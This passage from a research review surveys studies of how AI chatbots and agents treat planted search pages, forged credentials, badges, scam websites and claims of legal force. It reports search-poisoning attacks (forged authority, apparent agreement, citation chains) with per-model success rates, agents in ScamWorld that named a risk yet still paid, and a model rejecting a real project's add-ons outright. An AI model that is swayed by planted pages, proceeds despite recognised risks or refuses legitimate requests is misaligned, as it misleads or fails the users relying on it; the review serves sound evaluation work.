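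The warnings in the study by Guerra and colleagues support the same conclusion. When the question was sceptical, the planted content appeared almost as often, but the share of answers using it without a warning fell from 25% to 15%. The models could sometimes recognise that a claim had little support, but they were less likely to mention this when the user expressed no doubt. This resembles the finding that models can often identify the better source without acting on it.

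Chatbots can also handle false claims better than search engines do. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse. However, state propaganda attracts fact-checkers, so the chatbots may have had corrections to draw on that nobody would write for an obscure licence.

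Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after the charity had written about the claims. Some chatbots might therefore still treat a certificate as valid after a regulator publishes a notice that it has no legal effect, either because the search misses the notice or because the model doesn't use it properly.

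The figures from Guerra and colleagues can be split into two steps:

share using planted content without a warning = share using it × share of those with no warning

For all 504 answers, this is 29.6% × 73.2% = 21.6%. Search limits the first figure, since a model cannot use a page it never receives. The second depends on how the model treats the pages it receives. Better search results would improve the first figure, but even with the same results, a model would mislead fewer people if it mentioned when its only source was the claim's promoter.

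Poor search results excuse a model's mistakes on some questions more than on others. If a model tells the user that all AI companies must comply with the licence, the model is mostly at fault, because its general knowledge of law should have been enough to prevent the mistake. If the user asks how many companies have adopted the licence, the model can only report the group's figure, attribute it to the group, and say that it found no independent source.

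## Whether seals and invented credentials change what models recommend

The invented Open Training Consent Licence has a round blue seal that its own authors drew. A model that comes across the seal could ignore it, count it as evidence, or find out who issued it. Two comparisons would tell these responses apart. If R is how often a model recommends something, then

effect of showing a seal = R(seal, no issuer's record) − R(no seal, no issuer's record)

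effect of the issuer's record = R(seal, issuer's record) − R(seal, no issuer's record)

A careful model would score near zero on the first and high on the second. Researchers have come close to measuring the first effect several times, but none of the experiments below varied the issuer's record. Most of them also test which product or service a model picks, not how it judges a document's standing.

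### Forged authority and apparent agreement

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models recommend an invented brand after a search turns up planted pages about it. The test, called SearchGEO, has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. The models searched stored copies of real Google results, in which the researchers had replaced the top result or the top three with the planted pages, so nothing false went onto the live web.

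Each of 13 models answered every question once with clean results and once under each of six attacks. With clean results, no model recommended an invented brand in any of the 572 runs. Two of the attacks hid the claim in parts of a page that people do not see, and another put it only in the search summary. These rarely worked, with average success rates between 0.3% and 2.4%. The other three imitated signs that people use to judge trustworthiness:

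- **Forged authority:** one page appeared to come from an institution or an expert. It succeeded 14.2% of the time on average.
- **Apparent agreement:** three pages of different kinds, such as a review, a forum thread and a news article, made the same recommendation without mentioning each other. This succeeded 24.8% of the time.
- **Authority with citations:** a review cited an authoritative-looking page, and a forum post cited both. This succeeded 37.2% of the time.

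The table gives the success rates in per cent. The last two columns cover all six attacks.

| Model | Forged authority | Apparent agreement | Authority with citations | All attacks | All attacks, legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.8 | 9.1 | 22.7 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 29.5 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
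| Grok 4.3 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 29.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.4 | 9.1 | 31.8 | 9.1 | 18.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 13.6 | 29.5 | 40.9 | 14.4 | 18.2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 25.0 | 29.5 | 45.5 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.7 | 34.1 | 61.4 | 20.1 | 40.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 21.2 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.0 | 45.5 | 75.0 | 25.8 | 47.0 |
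| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3 | 72.7 | 65.9 | 31.4 | 43.9 |
| Average | 14.2 | 24.8 | 37.2 | 13.4 | 19.3 |

The choice of model mattered most: overall rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers ran the test in the first half of 2026, and companies have since released newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the individual rates are already dated. The wide spread between models is more likely to last, so a result for one chatbot is a poor guide to another.

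Legal questions were the second most vulnerable group here, at 19%, behind consumer technology (22%) and well ahead of health (7%) and finance (5%), although an earlier section suggested that models might be harder to fool about law. Forged authority alone succeeded on 23.8% of legal questions, and both of the stronger attacks succeeded on 42.0%. But the researchers had worded these questions as requests for practical help so that the answer could name a brand, and a model can recommend a doubtful legal service without believing anything false about the law. The results therefore apply more to questions like "Which certificate should we get?" than to questions like "Do we have to obey this licence?"

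The test counted a recommendation as a success for the attacker even if it came with a caveat, so telling the user to try the invented service first and then consult a lawyer would count. Some attacks that failed by this rule still changed the answer. The researchers scored answers from 0 (in line with the correct answer) to 1 (fully in line with the planted claim), where 0.25 meant a neutral mention of the invented brand and 0.5 meant offering it as one option, with hedging. When the "authority with citations" attack failed, 15.0% of the answers still moved by at least 0.3 compared with the clean run. A chatbot might similarly decline to call a licence binding but list it among the frameworks that AI companies follow, giving it more standing than it has.

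SearchGEO does not isolate the effect of looking official, because it did not test the same forged page without the credentials. In a follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash, a single page from the apparent-agreement set succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 27% for forged authority in the main test. This suggests that a good part of the 27% came from having a favourable page at the top of the results, which fits the view that the search is to blame. It does not show that the credentials had no effect, because the pages also differed in other ways.

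The models that resisted did so in different ways, none of which amounts to asking an issuer whether a credential is real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out that some results might be coordinated and based its answer on the rest. GPT-5.4 mini ran few searches, and Chen and colleagues think it relied on what it had learned in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched the most, averaging 4.9 searches per question, but still fell for 9.1% of the attacks.

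Users also cannot rely on a model to spot the problem afterwards. On the consumer technology questions, the models rated the credibility of their own misled answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average. GPT-5.4 mini, used as an outside judge with no information about the attacks, rated the same answers at 0.30.

The researchers also tried a defensive prompt on three of the more vulnerable models, instructing them to rank evidence by type, look for two or three independent sources and treat web pages as possibly hostile. The success rate of forged authority fell from 25.0% to 4.5% for MiniMax M2.7, but only from 27.3% to 25.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. When the three models ran inside OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with nearly default settings, forged authority succeeded 59.1% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash, while the other two models became safer. The researchers did not work out which part of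 OpenClaw caused these changes.

### Several sources or several copies

In the follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers varied the number of planted pages from one to three. With apparent agreement, the success rate rose from 39% to 55% and then 77%. With forged authority, where the added pages were copies of the same page, the rate stayed roughly flat. The position of the planted pages in the results (top, middle or bottom) made no significant difference.

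This seems to conflict with the repetition effect that Schuster and colleagues found, where showing one user's claim twice was enough to overturn a preference for the government's version. There are at least three possible reasons for the difference:

- Schuster and colleagues measured small changes in the probability of two answers, with no other evidence available. Chen and colleagues recorded only whether a full answer recommended the brand, and the model could also see several real search results. A second copy might have had an influence too small to change the recommendation.
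- The copies had different jobs. In the earlier test, the repeated claim came from a weak source and had to beat a contradictory claim from a strong one. In SearchGEO, the repeated page already looked authoritative, and the real results did not contradict it directly because nobody had written about the invented brand.
- Gemini 3 Flash is newer and stronger than the 13 open models in the earlier test. It may be better at noticing that two pages are identical.

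Running both tests on the same models would show which explanation is right. Even if the third is right, identical text is much easier to notice than a common origin. The three "independent" pages in SearchGEO all came from the same researchers, and together they worked about twice as well as one page. So if the six people who wrote the licence issue a press release and ten websites copy it word for word, a newer model may give the copies little extra weight. But if a start-up, a supporter on a forum and a trade blog each put the same claim in their own words, the model could treat them as three separate confirmations.

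### Invented awards and clinical trials

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested fake credentials more directly. They built a simulated market in which AI agents shopped for customers and other AI agents represented restaurants or building contractors. In one condition, a business added invented credentials to its description. A restaurant might claim a listing in the Michelin guide, a nomination for a James Beard award (a US restaurant prize), organic certification and a top hygiene rating. The researchers compared the payments the business received with what it received when its description was honest.

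Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely reacted to the invented credentials, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also fairly stable. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were more easily swayed, and the last two clearly paid more to businesses with invented credentials. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The stronger models' resistance is encouraging, but the task made it easier. Each customer wanted particular dishes or services and one or two features, such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. An award did not help meet these requirements, so an agent could ignore it without judging whether it was real. The agents could search the market, exchange messages and pay, but they could not check a credential with the body that awarded it. Bansal and colleagues therefore measured how agents respond to credentials they cannot verify. They also found a much larger bias, unrelated to credentials, toward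 the first offer an agent received, which agents accepted 60% to 100% of the time.

Credentials had far more influence when the products were otherwise equal. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to choose between skincare products. When a well-known brand and an unknown one had identical ratings, prices and reviews, the unknown brand won about 4% of the time. When the researchers added claims of authority to its description, such as an invented clinical trial, the unknown brand won 73% of the time overall (55% with Claude Sonnet, 69% with GPT-4o mini and 99% with Gemini 3 Flash).

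Gemini 3 Flash is newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which mostly ignored fake awards in the simulated market. The contrast suggests that the task matters at least as much as the model's age. A credential seems to act as a tiebreaker, much as self-praise did when models had to choose between identical software tools. Companies comparing AI ethics certificates often face this kind of choice, because the sellers promise similar things and almost no independent reviews exist.

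When claims of authority were worded more aggressively, the unknown brand's success rate rose to 93% for GPT-4o mini but fell to 9% for Claude Sonnet. Chu and Hou call these patterns exploratory because they tried only three levels of intensity. Claude Sonnet seems to have discounted claims that sounded too good to be true. But it had no record of the claimed trial to look up, and the researchers did not test a genuine trial for comparison.

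### Badges and expert recommendations in online shops

Some badges come from a party other than the seller. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and randomly gave products an "Overall Pick" badge, which the marketplace would award, or a "Sponsored" tag, which marks an advertisement. They also varied price, rating, number of reviews and page position. Because the badges were assigned at random, any effect came from the badge and not from the product's quality.

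They estimated a coefficient β for each badge. If a product has probability p of being the model's choice without the badge, then its probability with the badge is

p′ = p·e^β / (1 − p + p·e^β).

For Claude Sonnet 4, β for the "Overall Pick" badge was 1.06, so the badge raised a product's chance from 10% to 24.3%. The table applies the formula to each model. The last column gives the price increase that would cancel out the badge's benefit.

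| Model | No badge | "Sponsored" | "Overall Pick" | Price increase offset by "Overall Pick" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10% | 8.9% | 24.3% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 8.0% | 19.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 7.9% | 42.6% | 138% |

The models distinguished between an endorsement and an advertisement, as we would expect if they rank sources sensibly. Trusting the marketplace's own badge is also reasonable, because a seller cannot normally award it. However, the models could not confirm where the badge came from, and the study included no counterfeit badges. The badge's effect persisted when the models received the products as a plain text list, so it depends more on the wording, which anyone can copy, than on the badge's appearance. No test has yet shown whether a model would recognise that "Overall Pick" means nothing in a seller's own description.

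When the researchers told the models to ignore position and prioritise price, the badge lost much of its influence. Similarly, awards had little influence in the simulated market because customers had specific requirements. A user who asks a chatbot for a certificate that a named regulator accepts may therefore get better advice than one who asks for "a good AI ethics certificate".

In a newer study, *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much a one-sentence endorsement is worth in price. They gave models a choice between two products matched on price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of them. They then raised the endorsed product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If S(g) is the share of choices that go to the endorsed product when it costs a fraction g more than the other, the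 value of the sentence is the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½.

For GPT-4o, the experts' recommendation was worth 19.8% of the price of a pair of headphones, compared with 2.0% for a neutral sentence. It was worth 14.0% for Llama 3.3 70B, 8.4% for GPT-4o mini and 1.6% for Claude Sonnet. Claude Sonnet was also very sensitive to price, so its low figure does not mean that the recommendation had no effect on its choices. When prices were equal, all six text models in the comparison chose the endorsed product at least 75% of the time.

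The experts' field mattered as well. A coffee machine recommendation from audio experts carried almost no weight with GPT-4o (1.9%), while one from experts in the right field carried 21.6%. This matches Patrick Wilson's point that authority holds only within a sphere. Sensitivity to field offers little protection from a self-declared standard, though, since a group that writes a licence about AI consent will naturally describe itself as an authority on that subject.

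It is unclear how far the models treated the expert endorsement as evidence. For GPT-4o, saying that 9 out of 10 buyers keep a product was worth 22.3%, slightly more than the endorsement, even though the rival's description gave the same information by saying that 1 in 10 returns it. The endorsement named no expert or organisation, so there was nothing to check, and Buecheler and colleagues stipulated that it was true. Like the badge experiment, theirs tests the effect of having an endorsement, but not whether models can tell a genuine one from a fake.

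### Fake seals on scam websites

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in this group of studies. The researchers rebuilt 363 scam websites that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported, along with 53 legitimate ones, and asked web-browsing agents to carry out tasks on them, such as buying a product or booking a rental. Many of the scam sites had invented reviews, borrowed seals or false licences. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

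GPT-5.6 Luna went ahead with the payment or other harmful step in 11% of the scams, the lowest share of any model, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 35%, the highest. Official-looking claims did not make the scams more successful. On 25 of the websites, the main warning sign was a false claim to a licence or a regulator's authority, used to justify a payment. These sites deceived the models in 4% to 18% of cases, and every model did better on them than overall. The most successful scam sites looked like ordinary shops or services and asked for an ordinary payment.

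The researchers also asked the agents directly whether each website was legitimate or a scam. The agents identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of the cases in which they had gone ahead with the task. On a sample of 80 scam sites, they pointed to the fake licences and seals in 66% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. They explained how the scam worked on only a third to a half of the sites.

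So these models could treat a seal as a reason for suspicion. In another test, the researchers removed the fake reviews, seals and team pages from some of the sites. The agents were then deceived 5 percentage points more often, which would mean that the fake signals had helped them recognise the scams. The increase was too small to rule out chance, but it doesn't support the idea that seals made these agents more trusting.

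Recognising a suspicious seal is different from checking it, and the agents rarely looked further before they acted. In just 13 of the 492 cases of deception, the agent opened an "about", terms, reviews or contact page after the main warning sign appeared. When the researchers explicitly allowed two of the models to consult other websites, including a search engine and website-checking services, neither did so in 100 attempts. So when an agent calls a seal fake, it is usually inferring this from the rest of the page. This works on a site that promises an 8,000% return, but it may not work on a neat, sincere website run by six volunteers.

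The design also cannot show whether the agents would recognise a genuine seal. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fake trust signals appeared only on the scam sites. An agent that distrusted every seal would therefore have done well in this test, even though it would also reject genuine ones.

In nearly half of the cases of deception (220 of 492), the agent mentioned a specific risk but went ahead anyway. In many of these cases, it cited the user's request as justification, as if asking for a purchase meant accepting any terms the website added. If a manager asks a chatbot to "get us certified", it might likewise complete the application without saying whether the certificate is worth having.

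Tests of live chatbots support the same conclusion. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands. Risky shops appeared in 4% of Gemini's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 15% of Perplexity's. Of the answers that showed one, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned the shopper away. The problem was worst for smaller brands, as we would expect if the search is to blame. Podqi did not study the effect of seals, so its figures show how often chatbots pass on a bad source but not why.

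### Believing too much and dismissing too much

A model could avoid every fake credential by rejecting everything unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues found signs of this when they tested models on add-ons for AI assistants, where a recommendation can lead the user to install software. They gave ten high-stakes requests about OpenClaw add-ons to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, the two models that had done best in the main test.

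In 10 cases with clean search results, Claude never gave a useful answer, and in 8 of them it rejected OpenClaw, a real project, or the idea of using its add-ons. GPT-5.4 mini gave a useful answer every time. When the researchers planted three pages that recommended an invented add-on, Claude refused all 10 times, while GPT-5.4 mini accepted the add-on every time and supplied the command to install it. Across OpenClaw and two other families of add-ons, Claude accepted none of the 18 invented add-ons, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

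GPT-5.4 mini had resisted all but 2 of the 264 attacks in the main test, probably because its training data covered many password managers and diabetes treatments, which gave it good alternatives to an invented brand. The data covered much less about add-ons for recent software. If so, the add-on test is a better guide to how the model would treat a newly published licence or certificate, and a good score on familiar products is not reassuring.

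Claude's caution also varied. It stopped rejecting OpenClaw in less risky versions of four tasks, such as one where the add-on would only report flight prices and not book flights, but it still gave no useful answer in most of them. It also rejected nothing genuine in 11 clean tests involving another assistant and ordinary developer tools. These samples are small, and the rejections may be specific to OpenClaw.

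They still illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that a share g of the add-ons people ask about are genuine, and that accepting a fake one is k times as harmful as rejecting a genuine one. Using the rates from the ten OpenClaw cases, the expected harm per question is

- 0.8g for Claude, which rejects 80% of genuine requests and accepts no fakes;
- k(1 − g) for GPT-5.4 mini, which rejects nothing genuine and accepts every fake.

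If the two mistakes are equally harmful (k = 1), Claude's approach does less harm when fewer than about 56% of the add-ons are genuine. If accepting a fake is five times as harmful, the threshold rises to about 86%. Caution is probably justified for software that can move money. It is less clearly justified for licences, because some are enforceable and dismissing those does real harm.

Caution mainly hurts newcomers. Chu and Hou also gave their three models sets of ten identical skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. The invented brands stand in for any unknown small company, and a model that treated standards this way would never recommend a good new one over an established one of equal quality. But the preference was weak. When Chu and Hou set one unknown brand against the famous one, the models chose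 the unknown brand 64% of the time if it had a slightly better customer rating.

An unknown brand could thus overcome its disadvantage with real evidence of quality or with an invented clinical trial, and the models could not tell the two apart. When one of nine unknown brands claimed clinical evidence, the famous brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. When all nine did so, the share recovered to 94%, because the claims no longer distinguished any of them. Honest newcomers that made no such claims received no recommendations once their rivals made them. A market full of self-awarded AI certificates could end up the same way, with genuine certificates giving no more advantage than the rest.

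A general instruction to be sceptical or trusting mostly trades accepting fake credentials for rejecting real ones, or the reverse. To reduce both errors, a model needs evidence that differs between real and fake credentials, such as an entry in the issuer's own register. A warning can still be worthwhile where the fakes are crude. In ScamWorld, adding a sentence to the user's request saying that some websites may be scams cut deception by 24 percentage points across three models, and reduced task completion on legitimate sites by only 3 points. But those legitimate sites gave the agents little reason for doubt, and ScamWorld did not test whether a warned agent would accept a genuine certificate from an unfamiliar organisation.

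## Whether models overstate legal force

Researchers do not appear to have asked AI models directly, in any published study, whether a voluntary standard, a draft, a private licence or a certificate is legally binding. Tests of seals and credentials mostly measure what models recommend, and tests of legal knowledge mostly measure whether models know what a law requires. So nobody yet knows how often a chatbot would tell AI companies that they must obey the invented Open Training Consent Licence.

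Related research shows that models do make mistakes about legal force. It helps to separate four of them:

- inventing a rule, such as an "AI Consent Act" that makes the licence compulsory
- citing a real rule that does not apply, such as an EU copyright rule for a company that EU law does not cover
- treating guidance as law, such as reporting a ministry's advice on artists' consent as a duty
- treating binding private terms as optional, such as telling a company that accepted the licence in a contract that it can ignore the terms because no legislature passed them

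A model usually overstates legal force when it invents a rule or treats guidance as law. It understates legal force when it dismisses private terms, and it can do either when it cites the wrong rule. Researchers have studied invented rules the most, and nobody seems to have tested how models handle private terms.

### Invented and misapplied rules

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports the first preregistered test of AI research tools sold to lawyers. The researchers put 202 questions about US law to three products that look up documents before answering, and to GPT-4 without any documents. The answers to 70 questions depended on the place or date, for instance because a court had overturned an earlier case. Another 22 questions contained a false premise. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support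 it.

The three products hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, either refusing to answer or leaving out its sources.

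Some of the errors were about which legal authority controls. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool relied on a description of *Casey* in another case, which it cited. That case was real and still valid, so a lawyer who checked only whether the citation was valid would have missed the mistake.

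The researchers tested these products in 2024, so the error rates are now mainly of historical interest. Newer models still perform poorly on less familiar laws. In July 2026, Alrajeh asked three freely available models without web search, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which articles of two data protection laws covered various subjects (*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, 2026). When a correct article existed, the models named it 94% to 100% of the time for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but only 7% to 40% of the time for Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. Results were similar in Arabic and English.

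Some questions had no correct article, and the instructions explicitly allowed the models to say so. The models still made up an answer to 48% of such questions about the Saudi law. Their stated confidence did not help identify fabrications, because 91% of all fabricated citations came with a confidence of at least 0.8.

Two of Alrajeh's traps concerned a rule's status. When asked about a repealed article of the Saudi law, the models described its supposed content in 2 of 4 answers. When asked which article of the law set certain deadlines, they named an article in 6 of 9 answers, although the deadlines appear only in the law's implementing regulations. In this second case, the models got the source of the duty wrong but did not overstate its legal force, because companies have to follow the regulations too.

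A model with web search would at least have the text of an unfamiliar law or licence, so it should be less likely to invent the terms.

A model can also mislead people by citing a real rule but missing an exception in it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who loses a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model could say yes and cite a genuine rule that sets a 30-day limit, but another part of the same rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

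Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that a legal claim needs a source that exists, supports the claim, applies to the situation, is up to date and has the status the model gives it. They say that existing tests often don't check whether a source is binding. They tried their scheme on 18 answers they had written themselves, so their results show that it can separate these failures but don't measure how often they occur in models' answers.

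Search systems may make misapplied rules more likely. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, de Martim (2026) argues that ordinary retrieval finds text that resembles the question, while legal validity depends on three things that resemblance does not capture:

- **A provision's place in the text.** One item in Article 150 of Brazil's constitution refers to religious entities and temples. On its own, it creates no rule. The prohibition is in the opening words of the article, which a search that cuts documents into short passages could leave behind.
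- **The date.** An amending law often gives only the new wording of the provisions it changes, so a system may need to combine several documents to work out what the law was on a given day. A law can also enter into force on one date and start to apply on another.
- **The official act behind it.** A rule is valid because an authorised body adopted it, however often other documents repeat it.

The last point is the most relevant to self-declared standards. The licence's terms do not become law just because a hundred web pages call them "requirements". The argument is theoretical, and de Martim did not measure how often search systems make these mistakes. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, add that a specific law normally takes priority over a general one. To apply this principle, a model may need facts it cannot find on a web page, for example whether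 the user is a consumer or an employee.

### The EU AI Act challenge

Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, tested newer systems on the EU AI Act, which people have written about extensively. They wrote 110 open-ended questions, each with up to five points that a correct answer had to cover. Between May and August 2026, they put the questions to five purpose-built assistants, and to three general systems for comparison. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, and a human reviewer checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with all of them.

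In the harder version of the test, each question followed a long conversation. The user then objected that the first answer might contain hallucinations, and the team graded the second answer. The table shows how often an answer covered every required point, along with two other scores from the easier version.

| System | All points correct, easier version | All points correct, harder version | Expected provisions cited | Professional, clear tone |
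|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 87.0% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with excerpts from the Act | 89.4% | 89.1% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 86.4% | 93.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 84.8% | 89.7% | 100% |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 80.0% | 70.8% | 99.1% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 85.2% | 67.7% | 98.5% |
| Unnamed model with built-in search, from early 2025 | 70.9% | 76.7% | 53.6% | 99.1% |
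| Anonymous university lab | 62.7% | 61.8% | 66.0% | 97.3% |

Good systems can answer most questions about a famous law. But the weakest system sounded almost as professional as the best, so users cannot judge an answer's accuracy by its tone.

The most common failures included both overstating and understating legal force. One question was about a company that wanted to use a high-risk AI system for a new purpose that was not high-risk. The answer key said the company would not need to keep logs for that use, but 39 of the 48 judgements on this point were failures. Pharos Labs's assistant, for example, told the company to keep logs for at least six months, which is a real rule but, according to the answer key, does not apply to that use.

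Another question was whether a provider that discovers a risk must investigate it, correct it or do both. The provider must do both, but Pharos Labs's assistant understated the law by answering that immediate correction was necessary only if the system broke the rules.

When asked whether a system that only removes duplicate information in a high-risk field counts as high-risk, most models answered "not necessarily". The answer key required a clear no, so this became the most frequent error. But the hedged answer seems reasonable, because the exception for such minor tasks does not cover systems that profile people, a limit mentioned in the test's own sample conversation. The answer key for a test of legal force should accept justified caution.

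When asked to list the Act's risk categories, systems often included "limited risk" without explaining that the Act does not define this term, which came close to mistaking commentary for law. This error accounted for 33 failures out of 48. The challenge otherwise provides little evidence about how systems treat guidance or standards, because its answer key covered only the original Act, as of 1 May 2026, and excluded guidance and later amendments.

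### Guidance treated as law

Skura and colleagues came closer to testing binding status when they asked nine models to find and label the references in their collection of court decisions and UN resolutions. Treaties and non-binding texts, such as action plans, often appear there in identically built sentences. The researchers scored each label with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's labels that were correct and R is the share of the true references that it found and labelled correctly. A perfect score is 1.

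Given only written definitions, the models scored between 0.10 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 0.52 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) on non-binding texts. With five worked examples, they scored between 0.33 and 0.71. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the most, from 0.18 to 0.71, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got slightly worse. The large gains suggest that some models had the necessary knowledge but needed examples showing which texts count as non-binding.

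These scores do not measure how often models mistook guidance for law. A model also lost marks if it overlooked a reference or included one word too many, and the test contained only 37 references to non-binding texts.

*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar task, in which models rank legal texts by their authority and relevance to a situation, such as a settlement without clean water. The correct rankings put binding treaties above non-binding guidance. Gemini 3 did best but passed only 24% of the time, followed by GPT-5 (23%), Claude Opus 4.7 (18%) and the much smaller Qwen 3.5-9B (3%).

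The pass mark was strict, however. The researchers compared each ranking with the correct one using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

The low ranking scores are weak evidence that models confuse guidance with law. A model needed at least 0.7 to pass. Five texts form ten pairs, so a model that got two pairs wrong scored (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6 and failed. It could fail this way by putting the treaties in the wrong order, even if it placed every treaty above every guidance document. When the models only had to choose the rule that applied, the three larger ones were right 72% to 77% of the time.

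*BMMS* (2026) indicates the direction of error more clearly, though on a slightly different question. A panel of language models selected obligations that bind AI systems from several kinds of document, and a human expert then checked 30 items the panel had kept and 30 it had rejected. The expert agreed with keeping 94% of the items from AI companies' specifications for their own models, 67% of those from conduct regulation and 50% of those from analytical guidance. Among the items it kept, the panel was therefore wrong most often when it treated guidance as binding. The expert would also have kept 56% of the items that the panel rejected from the company specifications.

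The subgroups are very small. An obligation can also "bind an AI system" in the sense that it sets out how the system should behave, even if no court can enforce it. The result is a reason to test models on guidance but does not give a usable error rate.

### Private terms treated as optional

A model may be too quick to treat private groups' rules as optional because such groups cannot make law. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites an 1893 case, *Bibb v. Allen*, in which the US Supreme Court held that the rules of the New York Cotton Exchange, a private body, formed part of contracts for future delivery made on the exchange, so traders there had to follow them. In another case, a court applying New York law held that a contract's reference to industry rules also covered later versions, because the parties knew the rules would change and had used broad wording.

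A web search would find the exchange's rules but not a particular trader's contract, so a model can't always tell from public documents whether private terms bind the user. It has to ask whether the user has signed or accepted anything, or say that its answer depends on this. Taranukhin and Shwartz would count such a question as part of a good answer, but they would mark down a model that avoided mistakes by refusing to say anything useful.

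Most of the tests above would not catch a model that wrongly dismissed private terms, because they ask about public law.

### Verdicts that do not depend on the rule

Some researchers give a model a rule and ask whether someone has complied. These tests don't cover whether the rule is binding, but they show how closely the model's answers follow the legal text.

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 120 fictional descriptions of high-risk AI systems, together with the relevant article of the EU AI Act. The models rated the likelihood of compliance from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared these ratings with the median rating from three legal experts. Agreement ranged from 0.62 (o3 mini) to 0.86 (Gemini 2.5 Pro), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts on all but seven descriptions.

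Some models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini rated compliance higher than the experts did for 54% of the descriptions and lower for only 2%. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh and critical made it less lenient but made its ratings worse in other ways. GPT-5 had almost no bias in either direction, so leniency may have been a weakness of older models. A lenient model could tell a company that it has met a binding rule when it hasn't, which is as risky as telling it that the rule is optional.

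Agreement with experts does not prove that a model used the rule, however. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, gave five models real cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, each with the rule that applied. They then changed the rule, leaving everything else the same. They deleted it, swapped it for a rule from another area, or reversed its duties by changing "must" to "must not". For each type of change, they measured

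share of verdicts changed = cases where V(case, original rule) ≠ V(case, altered rule) / all cases,

where V is the model's verdict of compliant or non-compliant. Deleting the rule changed 5% of verdicts on average, reversing its duties 7%, and swapping it 8%. The four general-purpose models still judged 90% to 92% of the original cases correctly. The fifth, a safety filter that the researchers had adapted for the task, did little better than chance.

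The models could often reach the right verdict from the description alone. For example, a model hardly needs the text of the law to guess that a company broke it by leaking customers' medical records. In the cases where deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, swapping the rule changed between 73% and 100% of verdicts. This shows that the models could use the rule, although a high figure is unsurprising because the researchers chose cases where the verdict was sensitive to it.

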